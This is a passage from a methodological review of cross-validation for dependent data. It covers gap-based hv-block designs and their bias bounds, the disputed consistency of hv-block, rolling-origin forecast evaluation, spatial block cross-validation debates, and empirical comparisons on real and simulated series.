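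This is the coefficient in Li's limit of $2M\beta(d)$ on the bias from later training data, where $M$ is the largest possible size of the error measure. The proof has three steps:

1. If the mixing coefficient is $\beta(d)$, we can construct a substitute for the later training data that is independent of everything up to the test point and differs from the real data with a probability of at most $\beta(d)$.
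2. When the substitute equals the real data, the model is the same and so is its error.
3. When they differ, the measured error changes by at most $2M$, because it always lies between $-M$ and $M$.

The bound is the probability multiplied by the largest change. A second bound also includes the training data before the test point in the same way. It measures the distance from a test in which the training data on both sides are independent of the test point.

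For the autoregression with normally distributed shocks, a variant of Li's bound works out to

$$M\sqrt{-\ln\left(1-\varphi^{2d}\right)},$$

which is almost exactly $M\varphi^d$ once $d$ is more than about ten steps. In other words, the bias is at most the largest possible error times the autocorrelation that remains at distance $d$. With $\varphi = 0.9$, a gap of 20 limits the bias to 11 percent of $M$, a gap of 30 to 4 percent, and a gap of 45 to less than 1 percent.

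The actual bias can be far smaller than the bound. In the seven-day example, a gap of 20 leaves a bias of about 0.02 percent, and in Li's noise experiment the false skill had disappeared by a gap of 14. The bound also requires an error measure with a maximum, so it applies to squared error only if the forecaster caps it.

A forecaster who can estimate the correlation well can keep all the data and correct for the covariance instead of leaving a gap. Rabinowicz and Rosset add such a correction to ordinary cross-validation. Carmack and colleagues divide the error on the training data by a penalty that depends on the correlations. They compared their method with a design that deletes the neighbours of each test point, using four simulated curves of 75 or 150 points and 10,000 runs for each setting. Their method was usually more accurate, but deletion was sometimes better when the correlations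 had to be estimated from the data. They recommend deletion when the correlation structure is hard to estimate.

### Choosing the length

A gap that is too short leaves some of the leak, and one that is too long makes the estimate too pessimistic. Burman, Chow and Nolan's fixed share of the series is a cautious choice for people who don't know how fast the dependence fades. A gap of 10 percent removes 200 points from a middle fold of our series, however fast its dependence fades. Cooper and colleagues point out that earlier theory allows the gap to shrink as a share of the series as the series grows, under certain conditions on the dependence.

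Li's rule is that the gap should be the length of the target plus two or three memory lengths. The target length is the number of steps each answer covers, which is 20 for a 20-day total. A memory length, $\tau$, is the time in which the dependence falls by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. For $\varphi = 0.9$ it is 9.5 steps, so a forecaster of 20-day totals would need a gap of roughly 40 to 50 steps. With a gap of 45, a middle fold trains on 710 points.

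Li suggests using the half-life of the autocorrelation as the memory length, but this gives a shorter gap than the formula does. The half-life here is only 6.6 steps. A gap of three half-lives leaves an eighth of the correlation, while a gap of three memory lengths of 9.5 steps leaves a twentieth. A forecaster who measures half-lives should therefore probably use a gap of four or five half-lives.

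The autocorrelation of the series itself can also be the wrong thing to measure. Share returns are nearly uncorrelated from one day to the next, but large moves tend to follow large moves. Li therefore advises measuring the dependence in the model's inputs and errors, and reminds financial forecasters to allow for this clustering.

A common way to choose the gap is to fit a model, calculate its residuals (the actual values minus the fitted values) and use the distance beyond which two residuals are nearly uncorrelated. The argument for this is that the gap only has to remove the dependence the model hasn't explained. A temperature model that includes the season leaves residuals correlated over days, while one without it leaves residuals correlated over months. The weakness is that two models of the same series will then have different gaps. Otto, Fassò and Maranzano (2024), in *A review of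 regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics*, report this objection and list two alternatives that don't depend on a model. One measures the correlation in the raw data, and the other tests directly for the shortest distance at which a test point and a training point are independent.

A forecaster who compares several models should use the same gap for all of them, because otherwise they would have different amounts of training data. The longest gap any of them needs would be a safe choice.

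The same problem arises in data spread over space. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017), a review for ecologists, treats time as one of several sources of dependence, along with location, membership of a herd and evolutionary relatedness. Palaeoecologists, for example, estimate past sea temperatures from fossil plankton, using a model fitted to modern samples from places where the temperature is known. Neighbouring samples are alike, so the gap between training and test samples is a distance in kilometres.

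Trachsel and Telford (2025), in *H-block cross-validation*, compare three ways to choose this distance, using 300 modern samples from the North Atlantic:

- **An independent test set.** Leaving out one sample at a time gave a typical error of 1.28 degrees, but the same model had an error of 2.1 degrees in the South Atlantic. Trachsel and Telford widened the gap until the North Atlantic error also reached 2.1 degrees, which happened at 761 km.
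- **Residuals.** They measured how different two residuals were, on average, at each distance. The difference stopped growing at 794 km.
- **Simulated temperatures.** They generated 100 artificial temperature maps that were as smooth as the real one but had no connection with the plankton. A model can predict such a map honestly only as far as the map happens to resemble the real temperatures. They looked for the shortest gap at which the model's apparent skill came close to that level, and found 600 km.

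Trachsel and Telford call the three results similar, although the longest is almost a third longer than the shortest. They tried only five gap lengths, most of them 300 km apart, so the 600 km estimate is accurate only to within a few hundred kilometres. The first method also assumes that the South Atlantic is harder to predict only because it is further away. If its plankton respond differently to temperature, the method will give too long a gap. Forecasters could use a later period in place of another ocean, but then they could simply test on that period. The simulation method looks more useful for time series because it needs no extra data.

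Many researchers choose the gap by convention. *Beyond average warming* (2026), a study of how temperature varies within the day, uses five blocks and a gap of five curves, and repeats the division five times with shifted boundaries. *Adaptive Long-Run Variance Thresholding for Sparse Covariance Estimation in High-Dimensional Time Series* (2026) makes the gap optional and gives no theoretical justification for the procedure, though it performed reasonably well in simulations. *On tail-robust autocovariance matrix estimation for high-dimensional and potentially nonstationary time series* (2026) deletes the neighbouring block on each side of the test block. With five blocks of 200 points, testing on the middle block would leave 400 training points.

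The gap also has a maximum length if a model trains on any data from after its test points. Li proved that the nearest of these later training points is at most $(1-\alpha)T$ steps after a test point, where $\alpha$ is the share of the data used for training and $T$ is the length of the series. If a model trains on 800 of our 1,000 points, it can't keep its later training data more than 200 steps away from every test point. To keep that data 300 steps away, the model can train on at most 700 points.

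### Does hv-block find the best model?

Forecasters use cross-validation to choose between models as well as to estimate errors. A selection method is consistent if its probability of picking the model with the best predictive ability approaches 1 as the series grows. Shao showed in 1993 that cross-validation is not consistent when it leaves out one point at a time.

Suppose two models both describe the data correctly, but one has an extra coefficient whose true value is zero. Estimating that coefficient from $n$ points adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the forecast error, so the smaller model is slightly better. As the series grows, this advantage and the chance differences between the two test scores shrink at the same rate. With independent data, the larger model therefore scores better by chance about 16 percent of the time, however long the series is.

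Shao proposed training on a small part of the data and testing on the rest. With only $n_c$ training points, the useless coefficient adds $\sigma^2/n_c$ to the error, which is much more than it would add with a larger training set, and the large test set measures the difference precisely. For this to work, the test set has to become many times larger than the training set as the series grows.

Racine showed that h-block has the same fault as leaving out one point, because both test on one point at a time. The larger test blocks of hv-block were meant to fix this. Racine argued that hv-block meets the conditions of Shao's proof, and concluded that it is consistent for stationary series in general.

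Shao's proof is for a balanced incomplete block design (BIBD), a collection of equally large test sets in which every pair of points appears together equally often. For seven points, the test sets 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356 form such a design, with each point in three sets and each pair in exactly one. Zheng (2019) showed in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* that the test sets in hv-block cross-validation don't form such a design, so the proof doesn't cover them.

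A test block that slides along a series doesn't test all points, or all pairs of points, equally often. With ten points and blocks of five, the block has six positions. The first point is in one test set and the fifth is in five. The fifth and sixth points are together in four test sets, and the first and sixth are never together.

The proof needs this balance. *On model selection criteria for climate change impact studies* (2018), which adapts Shao's argument to climate data, shows one step that depends on it. That step averages the errors of a model fitted to all the data over all the test sets, then replaces the result with the model's average error over the whole series. The two are equal if every point is in the same number of test sets. In Zheng's example with ten points, however, the fifth point counts five times as much as the first.

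This matters because consistency requires test blocks that cover most of the series. If the blocks were short, only the points near the two ends would count too little. But with 1,000 points and test blocks of 801, the middle 602 points are in the test set at all 200 possible block positions and never in a training set, so every model learns only from points among the first 199 and the last 199.

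Despite Zheng's objection, hv-block may well be consistent for a different reason, because the two ends of a stationary series behave statistically like the middle. Racine's simulations support this, since hv-block found the right model more reliably than h-block or ordinary cross-validation when the series was long. Zheng reports that Racine encouraged the note, but there seems to have been no published proof of consistency or rebuttal since.

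Zheng checked 64 of the 129 papers that cited Racine's and found that ten repeated the mistaken claim that hv-block is consistent, including one by Carmack and colleagues in 2011. None of the others pointed out the mistake.

Even a proof would apply only to very long series. Cooper and colleagues studied short ones, with 100 simulated points and two candidate models, one of which lacked a useful input. They scored the models by the probability each gave to the left-out values. When they scored each value separately, the comparison increasingly favoured the worse model as the dependence between values grew. At the strongest dependence, it would have favoured the worse model almost every time even if the models' true scores had been known. When they instead scored each left-out block by the probability of all its values occurring together, the results hardly changed with the dependence. Blocks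 are therefore also useful because they make this joint scoring possible. A gap wouldn't have helped here, because the problem came from scoring each value separately.

Designs that are good for choosing models can be poor for estimating their errors. In the middle of our series, a test block of 801 points with a gap of 20 on each side leaves 159 points for training, and a model trained on those will usually forecast worse than one trained on all 1,000. A forecaster could use such a design to choose the model and another design to estimate its error.

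### Where gaps fail

If the memory is too long, a long enough gap leaves too little data for training. With $\varphi = 0.99$, the memory length is about 100 steps, and three memory lengths are 300. With a gap of 300 on each side, a middle fold trains on only 1,000 − 200 − 600 = 200 points. With $\varphi = 0.999$, one memory length is as long as the whole series. In some series, the correlation falls more slowly than by a constant percentage per step. If it falls as $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of steps, it is still 0.1 after 100 steps and takes 10,000 steps to reach 0.01.

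Hall and colleagues simulated 1,600 noisy points around a smooth wave and used cross-validation to choose how widely to average neighbouring points. When the noise had short memory, deleting 40 or 60 points on each side of the test point worked well. With long memory, no plausible number worked. In almost every run, cross-validation chose the narrowest average that the gap allowed, so the estimated curve followed the noise. In theory, deleting neighbours still leads to the best choice under long memory as the number of points grows.

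The noise in the long-memory case had a memory length of about 40 steps. Hall and colleagues tried gaps of up to 100 steps, or two and a half memory lengths, which is long enough under Li's rule. This is a reason to repeat a test with a longer gap and see whether the error rises, though it doesn't refute the rule, because smoothing a curve is a different task from forecasting.

Gaps also fail when the behaviour of the series changes. Suppose a town's daily electricity demand varies independently from day to day around a fixed level, with a variance of 1, and after day 500 the level rises permanently by five standard deviations. We test on days 401 to 600 with a gap of 20 days on each side, using a model that always forecasts the average of its training data. The model trains on 380 days at the old level and 380 at the new one, so it forecasts halfway between them, with a mean squared error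 of 7.25. The same model trained on only the first 380 days would forecast the old level throughout, with an error of 13.5.

A longer gap wouldn't help, because the model would still have training data from both levels. The mixing bound doesn't reveal the problem either. The daily values are independent, so $\beta(d)$ is zero at every distance, and the bound correctly implies that no information about individual test values leaks. The model has an advantage because its training data include values from the new level, which nobody could have observed on day 380. Li concludes that gaps can deal only with dependence in a stationary series, and that where the behaviour changes, the training data must come entirely from before the test period.

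## How can the error be estimated at the horizon of use?

Even when a model is trained only on earlier data, the tester still has to choose how far ahead to test, how often, and with how much training data. The natural choice is to copy the conditions of use. If a brewery orders malt six months ahead and refits its forecasting model every January, the test should consist of six-month forecasts from a model refitted every January, with only the figures the brewery would have had at the time.

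### Moving the forecast origin

Rolling-origin evaluation repeats such a test many times. The forecaster picks a past month as the forecast origin, fits the model on the data up to that month, makes the forecast and records the error. The forecaster then moves the origin forward and repeats the steps until the data run out. Hewamalage and colleagues trace an early description to Armstrong and Grohman in 1972. The method is also called time-series cross-validation, walk-forward testing or prequential evaluation.

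Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, pointed out that researchers had paid attention to which series and error measures to use, but had not formally analysed how to run the test. This made accuracy studies hard to replicate or compare. Tashman examined choices such as whether the forecast origin moves, whether the forecaster re-estimates the model each time, and whether the training window grows or slides.

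A growing window keeps all the data, so a model fitted at month 100 is trained on months 1 to 100. A sliding window of 40 months would include only months 61 to 100. Suppose the model forecasts the average of its training data, the noise has a variance of 1, and the level of the series rises by 5 after month 60. At month 100, the growing window contains 60 months at the old level, so its forecast is 3 too low and its mean squared error is about 10. The sliding window contains only months at the new level, so its error is 1.025. If the level had never risen, the growing window would have been slightly better, with an error of 1.01 compared with 1.025.

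Hewamalage and colleagues note that the choice between a growing and a sliding window hardly matters for exponential smoothing, which gives little weight to the distant past. It can matter for machine-learning models that give old and new training rows equal weight. For short series, they suggest starting with a growing window and switching to a sliding one later. The model in use should be trained with the same type of window as the tested model, because otherwise the test measures the error of a different model.

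A test should also refit the model as often as it will be refitted in use. Forecasters usually refit exponential smoothing and ARIMA models at every origin, unlike most machine-learning models. If the brewery refits only in January, its December forecasts come from parameters that are eleven months old. A test that refits every month would miss the effect of using older parameters. It would also take more computing, with 55 fits over 55 monthly origins instead of five.

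Publication delays lengthen the horizon of use. Suppose a statistics office publishes each month's figure two months late. At the end of month 60, the latest known value is for month 58, so the forecast origin is month 58, and a planner who wants a figure for month 66 has a horizon of use of eight months, not six. A test of this forecast should withhold months 59 and 60 as well as the later months.

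The values a model is trained to predict can also become known only after a delay, as with the 20-day totals. Some models learn to forecast six months ahead directly, from rows that pair one month's inputs with the value six months later. At month 60, the last complete row has inputs from month 54, so a test forecast made then has 54 training rows, or fewer if the inputs include earlier months.

Each horizon needs its own average error. In the autoregression with $\varphi = 0.9$, the mean squared error averages 0.49γ over the first six steps but is 0.72γ at the sixth, so the average understates the error at the sixth step by about a third. Vollmer and colleagues tested their hospital forecasts separately at one, three and seven days because hospitals can still cancel planned operations or hire agency staff with that much notice.

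Measuring error separately at each horizon also lets the forecaster use a different method at each one. *Sliding simulation* proposed choosing each horizon's method by its accuracy on data not used to fit it. On 111 series from the M-Competition, a forerunner of M4, this approach beat the competition's best method by a large margin.

### Ten years of data, six months ahead

Suppose we have 120 monthly values and need forecasts six months ahead. We want at least five years of training data, so the first origin is month 60, with a forecast for month 66. The last origin is month 114, with a forecast for month 120. This gives 55 errors, one for each origin.

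These errors overlap. The forecast from month 60 misses the changes in months 61 to 66, and the forecast from month 61 misses those in months 62 to 67, so the two errors share five of their six months. In a random walk, a shock in month 80 affects the six errors from origins 74 to 79. Two errors share no months only if their origins are at least six months apart. Starting at month 60 gives ten such origins (60, 66, 72 and so on up to 114), and starting at any of the next five months gives nine.

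This affects the standard error, which measures how much the average error would vary by chance from one test to another. For a long test, the variance of the average is about

$$\text{Var}(\bar L) \approx \frac{\sigma_L^2}{n}\left(1+2\sum_{d\ge 1}\rho(d)\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of errors, $\sigma_L^2$ is the variance of a single loss (here, a squared error), and $\rho(d)$ is the correlation between losses whose origins are $d$ steps apart. For independent losses the bracket equals 1. In a random walk with normally distributed shocks, six-month errors from origins $d$ months apart have a correlation of $(6-d)/6$, and the correlation between their squares is the square of that. The bracket is then about 4.1, so the 55 squared errors are worth about 14 independent ones.

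Ignoring the overlap would give a standard error of 19 percent of the mean squared error, but the correct figure is 38 percent. For the plain average of the errors, which shows whether the forecasts tend to run high or low, the bracket is 6, so the 55 errors give about as much information as nine independent ones.

We could avoid the formula by keeping only the ten non-overlapping errors, but that would raise the standard error to 45 percent, so the other 45 errors do add some information. The formula requires the correlations between errors, which are unknown in practice, and 55 errors give only rough estimates of them. For the best possible six-month forecast, errors are uncorrelated when their origins are at least six months apart, which leaves only five correlations to estimate. A poor model's errors can stay correlated for longer.

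Economists often compare two forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test, which takes the difference between their losses at each origin and checks whether the average difference is far from zero, allowing for correlation across origins. The difference often varies less than either loss, because a shock that spoils one forecast usually spoils the other too. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, complained that many researchers use the test to compare models, although it was meant for comparing forecasts, and argued that simpler and more convincing methods exist for comparing models. The test was designed for cases such as a brewery choosing between two suppliers' forecasts. An economist who wants to know which theory of beer sales is correct has a different question, which is harder to answer when data are held back for testing.

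Even a correct standard error covers only the kinds of months in the test period. Suppose the level of the series jumps in month 90. The six forecasts from origins 84 to 89 all miss it, so one event produces six large errors. We learn roughly how large an error a jump causes, but almost nothing about how often jumps happen.

The result of a test with a single origin can depend on which origin we choose. A six-month forecast from month 84 would miss the jump and make the model look terrible, while one from month 78 would make it look fine. Tashman wanted a test's result to be insensitive to the phase of the business cycle, which a single origin can't ensure. This dependence on the origin may be why the single test of XGBoost in Elche disagreed with the monthly ones.

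Suppose we want the average error over the whole period but test only a share $c$ of it, and the error in the untested part could be higher by $\Delta$ without any sign of it in the tested part. Li shows that every method of estimating the average then has a worst-case error of at least $(1-c)\Delta/2$. In our example the forecasts test 55 of 120 months, so $c$ is 0.46 and the worst-case error is at least $0.27\Delta$. An earlier first origin would lower this figure, but more origins in the same five years wouldn't.

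### Less training data at the start

An earlier first origin has a price, because the first models then have less data to learn from. Li proved that if the training data always precede the test data,

$$\alpha + c \le 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest share of the series that any of the tested models trains on. The proof is short. Let the earliest test point be at position $p$ in a series of length $T$. Its model can train on at most $p-1$ points, and all the test points lie among the other $T-p+1$. The two numbers add up to $T$.

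In our example the sum is 0.50 + 0.46 = 0.96. The missing 4 percent is months 61 to 65, because a six-month forecast made in month 60 or later reaches month 66 at the earliest. Blocked 5-fold cross-validation has a sum of 1.8, since each model trains on 80 percent of the data and the test blocks together cover all of it. Li showed that a scheme's sum can exceed 1 only if a model trains on data from after a test point, and that the excess is at most the largest share of the series that any model uses in this way.

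The models in a rolling test therefore have less training data than the model in use, which makes the test pessimistic. Suppose the model is a linear regression with 20 coefficients, fitted on the six-month rows described above, with independent noise. The tested models are fitted on 54 to 108 rows, and the model in use on 114. The table shows how much the measured error exceeds the true error for different first origins. The standard errors assume independent test errors, so they would be larger with overlap.

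| First origin | Errors | Smallest training share | Share tested | Mean squared error too high by | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 48 | 67 | 40% | 56% | 18% | 17% |
| Month 60 | 55 | 50% | 46% | 12% | 19% |
| Month 84 | 31 | 70% | 26% | 6% | 25% |
| Month 102 | 13 | 85% | 11% | 3% | 39% |

Starting the forecast origins late nearly removes the overestimation of the error, but makes the estimate very noisy. Li proved that, under fairly general conditions, no test share removes both problems. The choice is easier for a model with few coefficients. With two coefficients and a first origin at month 60, the measured error is less than 1 percent too high, so starting early makes sense.

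A slightly pessimistic test can pick the wrong model, though it may be harmless for setting a safety margin. Suppose the two-coefficient regression leaves out something useful, so that its noise has a variance of 1.25 instead of 1. Over the 55 origins, its mean squared error averages 1.28, against 1.36 for the 20-coefficient model, so the test favours the small model. When both are fitted at month 120, the large model is better, with an error of 1.22 against 1.27. Li makes the general point that small training sets favour simple models.

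Li advises plotting the error against the size of the training set instead of reporting one average, since the curve shows how the error changes as the training set grows. In *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors*, Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2015) proposed and tested a way of weighting the errors from successive origins. The error estimate also stops being too pessimistic if the model in use trains on a sliding window of the same length as in the test, though the model may then be less accurate.

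### When a gap makes the error too high

Some forecasters routinely leave a gap between training and test data. If the model will have yesterday's value when it is used, a gap that withholds that value makes the test too hard.

In the autoregression with $\varphi = 0.9$, the best one-step-ahead forecast has a mean squared error of 0.19γ. If someone who always forecasts one step ahead leaves out the ten values before each test point, the latest known value is eleven steps old, and the test gives an error of 0.90γ, nearly five times the correct value. The same test would still underestimate the error of forecasts fifty steps ahead, which is almost exactly γ.

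The gap can also reverse the ranking of methods. It raises the measured error of persistence from 0.20γ to 1.37γ, so a forecaster who trusted the test would reject persistence in favor of the mean, even though persistence needs no training and is five times as accurate in real use.

The harm a gap does depends on what it removes, and in this example it removed the values that the forecast starts from. A regression that takes yesterday's value as an input can lose ten training rows and still receive that value when it forecasts, in which case its error stays close to 0.19γ. Exponential smoothing has no separate inputs, so a gap in its training data also makes it forecast from older values. Anyone who reports a gap should say whether it removed only training rows or also the values that the forecast starts from.

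The gaps before and after a test block also serve different purposes. Data from after the block would never be available in use, so a gap there only removes a leak. Data from before the block would be available, except for late figures and rows whose outcomes are still unknown, so a gap there should be as long as the real delay. Li's bound for gaps on both sides uses independent training data as its standard, which suits a forecast far into the future but not one for tomorrow.

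### The same dispute among mapmakers

Ecologists who make maps have argued for years about how to estimate this kind of error. They might measure forest biomass at a few hundred places and use climate and satellite data to predict it everywhere else. The distance from a predicted place to the nearest measured one corresponds to the forecast horizon.

Roberts and colleagues argued for testing on blocks of land. In one simulation, they created 100 artificial landscapes of 50 by 50 cells and fitted a random forest to the abundance of a species in each. To find the true error, they used each model to predict the other 99 landscapes. Random splits greatly underestimated this error. Blocks gave much closer estimates if they were substantially wider than the roughly ten cells over which the model's errors were correlated.

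They also warned that leaving out whole blocks can make the error estimate too high. If the blocks follow a climate gradient, leaving one out may remove every cold place from the training data. The model then has to extrapolate to conditions it never trained on, which overstates the error for anyone who only wants predictions between the sampled places. The simulated estimates improved when Roberts and colleagues dropped test cells whose conditions had no match in the training data. The same problem can occur in time, for example when the held-out year contains the only heatwave on record.

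Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, went further and rejected blocks for maps altogether. They treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km part of the Amazon basin as the truth. In each run, they drew 500 cells, fitted a random forest with 28 predictors, mapped the whole area, and compared the true error with several estimates. They did 500 runs for each of three ways of choosing the cells.

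When the samples were spread evenly or at random, random cross-validation was nearly unbiased and the spatial methods overstated the error. The worst method deleted all training data within 350 km of each test point and severely overstated the error in every case. When the samples were clustered, random cross-validation understated the error, because the test points were closer to the training data than most of the map was. Wadoux and colleagues recommend checking a map at freshly chosen random locations, which needs no assumption about correlation. Some of these locations may lie close to a training sample, which is fair if the map contains many such places.

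The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do because they measured error for different uses. Roberts and colleagues tested how well a model predicts a new landscape, while Wadoux and colleagues tested how well it fills in the landscape its samples came from. Roberts and colleagues accept that random splits can be fair when a model will only predict within the area and period of its training data, but they still recommend blocks wherever the data are dependent. That seems too broad, but so does the opposing advice never to use blocks, because random splits did so badly with clustered samples. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) defends spatial methods for judging models but says its results probably don't apply to the accuracy of maps.

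*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) explains a method that Milà and colleagues proposed in 2022. The method leaves out one sample at a time for testing and chooses the training data so that the distances from test points to their nearest training points have the same distribution as the distances from the map's cells to their nearest samples. If most cells lie within 5 km of a sample, most test points should lie within 5 km of a training point.

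Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon experiment with a faster version of this matching and added two cases, one with moderately clustered samples and one in which the model had to predict an entirely unsampled region. Matching gave reliable estimates in every case except the unsampled region, where all the forms of cross-validation, including block cross-validation, were too optimistic because the region contained conditions that the samples lacked. Linnenbrink and colleagues advise restricting both the map and its reported accuracy to places that resemble the training data.

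Another method keeps the same test but changes how much each error counts. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) weight the errors so that the distances and environmental conditions in the test occur as often as they do in use. They tested this on nitrogen dioxide in Germany, where half of the 503 monitoring stations stand in the most densely populated 2 percent of the country. Pollution varies more in cities, so the unweighted tests overrepresented the places that are hardest to predict, and the weighted error was typically 15 to 35 percent lower. Nobody knows the true error across Germany, but in simulations where it was known, weighting by both distance and conditions was nearly unbiased. The drawback is that a few rural stations dominate the result, so the 503 stations were worth only about 63 equally weighted ones.

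For time series, Brenning and Suesse name the forecast horizon as a counterpart of distance, and the weights are easy to find. For example, a shop that orders stock once a quarter uses forecasts one, two and three months ahead equally often, so each horizon gets equal weight. In the autoregression, the average error at those three horizons is 0.33γ, which is the figure the shop needs. An average over six months would give 0.49γ.

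If a test measures errors only six months ahead, no weighting of those errors gives the error a year ahead. Weighting also requires the forecaster to know the conditions in which the model will be used. A mapmaker can count the rural and urban cells of Germany before making the map. Brenning and Suesse concede, however, that this is harder in forecasting when conditions keep changing, since a test can match the six-month horizon and still contain no recession.

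## When is ordinary cross-validation enough, and which designs come closest to the true error?

Rolling-origin tests leave less data for training, which is a problem when the series is short, so shuffled K-fold cross-validation would be the better choice wherever shuffling does no harm. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) proved in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that shuffled cross-validation is valid if the model forecasts a series only from its own past values and the model's errors are uncorrelated with each other.

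### Why shuffling can be harmless

In the earlier autoregression with $\varphi = 0.9$, forecasts are one day ahead and each row of the data pairs one day's value with the next day's. If the row that ends on 10 March is in the test fold, the row that starts on 10 March is usually in the training data, so the model trains on the value it has to forecast.

The model learns from that row only how much of a departure from normal carries over to the next day. To forecast 10 March better than past data alone allow, it would need information about that day's random shock, but the answer for 11 March contains a new shock, independent of the old one.

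When we estimated a flat curve by averaging each point's neighbours, autocorrelated noise made the estimate covary with the left-out value, and that covariance caused the leak. Here the only noise is the shock, so its covariance with the forecast is close to zero.

Models that memorise rows also gain little one day ahead. Copying the answer from a neighbouring row gives an error of about 0.20γ, while a one-day forecast without copying reaches 0.19γ, compared with 0.77γ seven days ahead. A model that blended yesterday's value with a copied value for the day after could in theory reach 0.105γ, but it would have to find the right row among hundreds with similar inputs.

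Lusompa (2025) objects in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* that the covariance between the forecast and the shock is generally not zero in a series of finite length, even if the fitted model is the true one. The shock of 10 March affects the inputs of later rows, and the model estimates $\varphi$ from those rows. Only the last row is unaffected, because no rows follow it. The bias can differ between candidate models, so it can change which one cross-validation selects.

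Lusompa accepts that the bias disappears as the series grows, but doesn't calculate its size. For a first-order autoregression with independent normal shocks, the covariance shrinks at least as fast as $1/T^2$, while the error from estimating $\varphi$ shrinks only as $1/T$. The bias therefore probably matters little in this case with a few hundred values. It could matter more with short series, or when the shocks are uncorrelated but dependent, as in share returns. Lusompa suggests blocked methods for anyone worried about it.

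### Where the argument breaks

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that cross-validation underestimates the true error when an underfitted model leaves correlated errors. Suppose a shop's sales depend on sales yesterday and a week ago, but the model uses only yesterday's. If its forecast is too high one Monday, it will probably be too high the next Monday too. Because the two errors are correlated, training on the second Monday provides information about the first.

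Too many lags do less harm to cross-validation than too few, because a model with extra lags still has uncorrelated errors. *lassopack* (2019), which describes programs for the statistics package Stata, therefore allows K-fold for autoregressions with too many lags, provided that nothing else is badly wrong with them. The extra lags make the forecasts worse, but cross-validation can detect that.

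Bergmeir and colleagues' proof does not cover models that use outside predictors. Suppose the shop forecasts ice cream sales from the temperature and the date, and a rival kiosk closes for three weeks. Sales are higher than the weather implies on each of those days, so the errors are correlated. A flexible model can learn the increase from the training days around a test day. Babii and colleagues point out more generally that standard cross-validation fails when a regression only approximates the real relationship and its errors are correlated as a result.

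The condition also fails for longer horizons, even if the model is exactly right. Seven-day forecasts made on successive days share six days of shocks, so in the autoregression with $\varphi = 0.9$ their errors have a correlation of 0.84. The proof therefore doesn't cover a model trained to forecast seven days ahead directly.

Shuffling isn't possible for some models. Exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks process a series one value at a time and carry a running state forward. Hewamalage and colleagues note that such models usually can't handle randomly missing values, which leaves only tests that preserve time order.

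### Checking the residuals

A forecaster can check the condition by testing whether the errors on the held-out points are correlated. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the Ljung–Box test, which combines the autocorrelations of the errors at several lags into one number:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of errors, $r_k$ is their autocorrelation at lag $k$, and $m$ is the number of lags. If the errors are uncorrelated, each lag adds about 1 to $Q$ on average. A $Q$ much larger than $m$ means the model has missed something.

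*CVar*, an R function by Caceres and Hyndman, runs K-fold cross-validation on an autoregressive model and applies this test. Its documentation advises against using the cross-validated error if the test is significant.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose 200 errors have an autocorrelation of 0.2 at lag 1 and none at other lags. With one lag in the test, $Q$ is about 8.1, well above the usual cutoff of 3.8. With 24 lags, the default in the R function, the other 23 lags add about 23 to $Q$ by chance. The total of 31 is below the cutoff of 36.4, so the forecaster would usually miss the correlation. A sensible precaution is to repeat the test with only a few lags, and again with enough lags to cover the season.

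The check also can't detect changes that haven't happened yet. Errors can be uncorrelated throughout the data and become large the month after.

### Tests on stationary series

Several experiments support shuffling under these conditions. In *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* (2012), Bergmeir and Benítez compared forms of cross-validation with a single test on the last block of each series, using stationary artificial and real data. They found that ignoring the dependence did no practical harm, and that cross-validation estimated the error more reliably than the last block did. They still recommended blocked cross-validation.

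Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo simulated 1,000 series of 200 values for each of three kinds of stationary series. Cross-validation estimated the error more accurately than testing on the last block did, as long as the model was correctly specified. They also found that shuffled K-fold compared favourably with modified cross-validation, which can leave very little training data when the series is short.

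In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) raise two objections to this evidence. First, the cross-validation results were averaged over many test folds, while the method it was compared with used only one test period, although it could easily have used several. Second, the series were stationary and mostly artificial, so the comparison could not show the harm of training on later data when a series changes over time.

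### Sixty-two real series

Cerqueira and colleagues therefore collected 62 real series, including water use in Porto, solar radiation, bicycle rentals, aerospace share prices, river flows and hospital energy use. Most had between 1,000 and 3,000 half-hourly, hourly or daily values. They always forecast the next value from the previous 6 to 30.

They used the first 70 percent of each series to estimate the error in 11 ways. Then they fitted the model on that whole part and treated its error on the last 30 percent as the true error. The main model was Cubist, which combines rules with linear regressions. A random forest and a penalised linear regression led to similar conclusions.

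The 11 designs fall into two groups:

- **Four forms of cross-validation:** shuffled, blocked, blocked with a gap, and modified, all with ten folds.
- **Seven designs that train only on the past:** a single holdout, a repeated holdout and five sequential designs. The repeated holdout picks ten random points in time, trains on the 60 percent of the data before each and tests on the next 10 percent. The sequential designs move forward through the series block by block or value by value, with a growing or sliding window, and one leaves a gap.

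On artificial data, the results depended on the kind of series. For a third-order autoregression, sequential blocks with a gap came closest to the true error on average, and a single holdout was furthest from it. For a moving-average series, in which each value depends on the current and previous shocks, blocked cross-validation with a gap was the best and the sequential block designs were the worst. For a seasonal series, the designs hardly differed.

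On the real series, the repeated holdout had the best average rank, followed by the single holdout. Blocked cross-validation was the best of the four cross-validation designs. Cross-validation tended to understate the true error because it lets the model train on data from after the test period. The holdouts and sequential designs tended to overstate the error because they train the model on less data than the final model uses.

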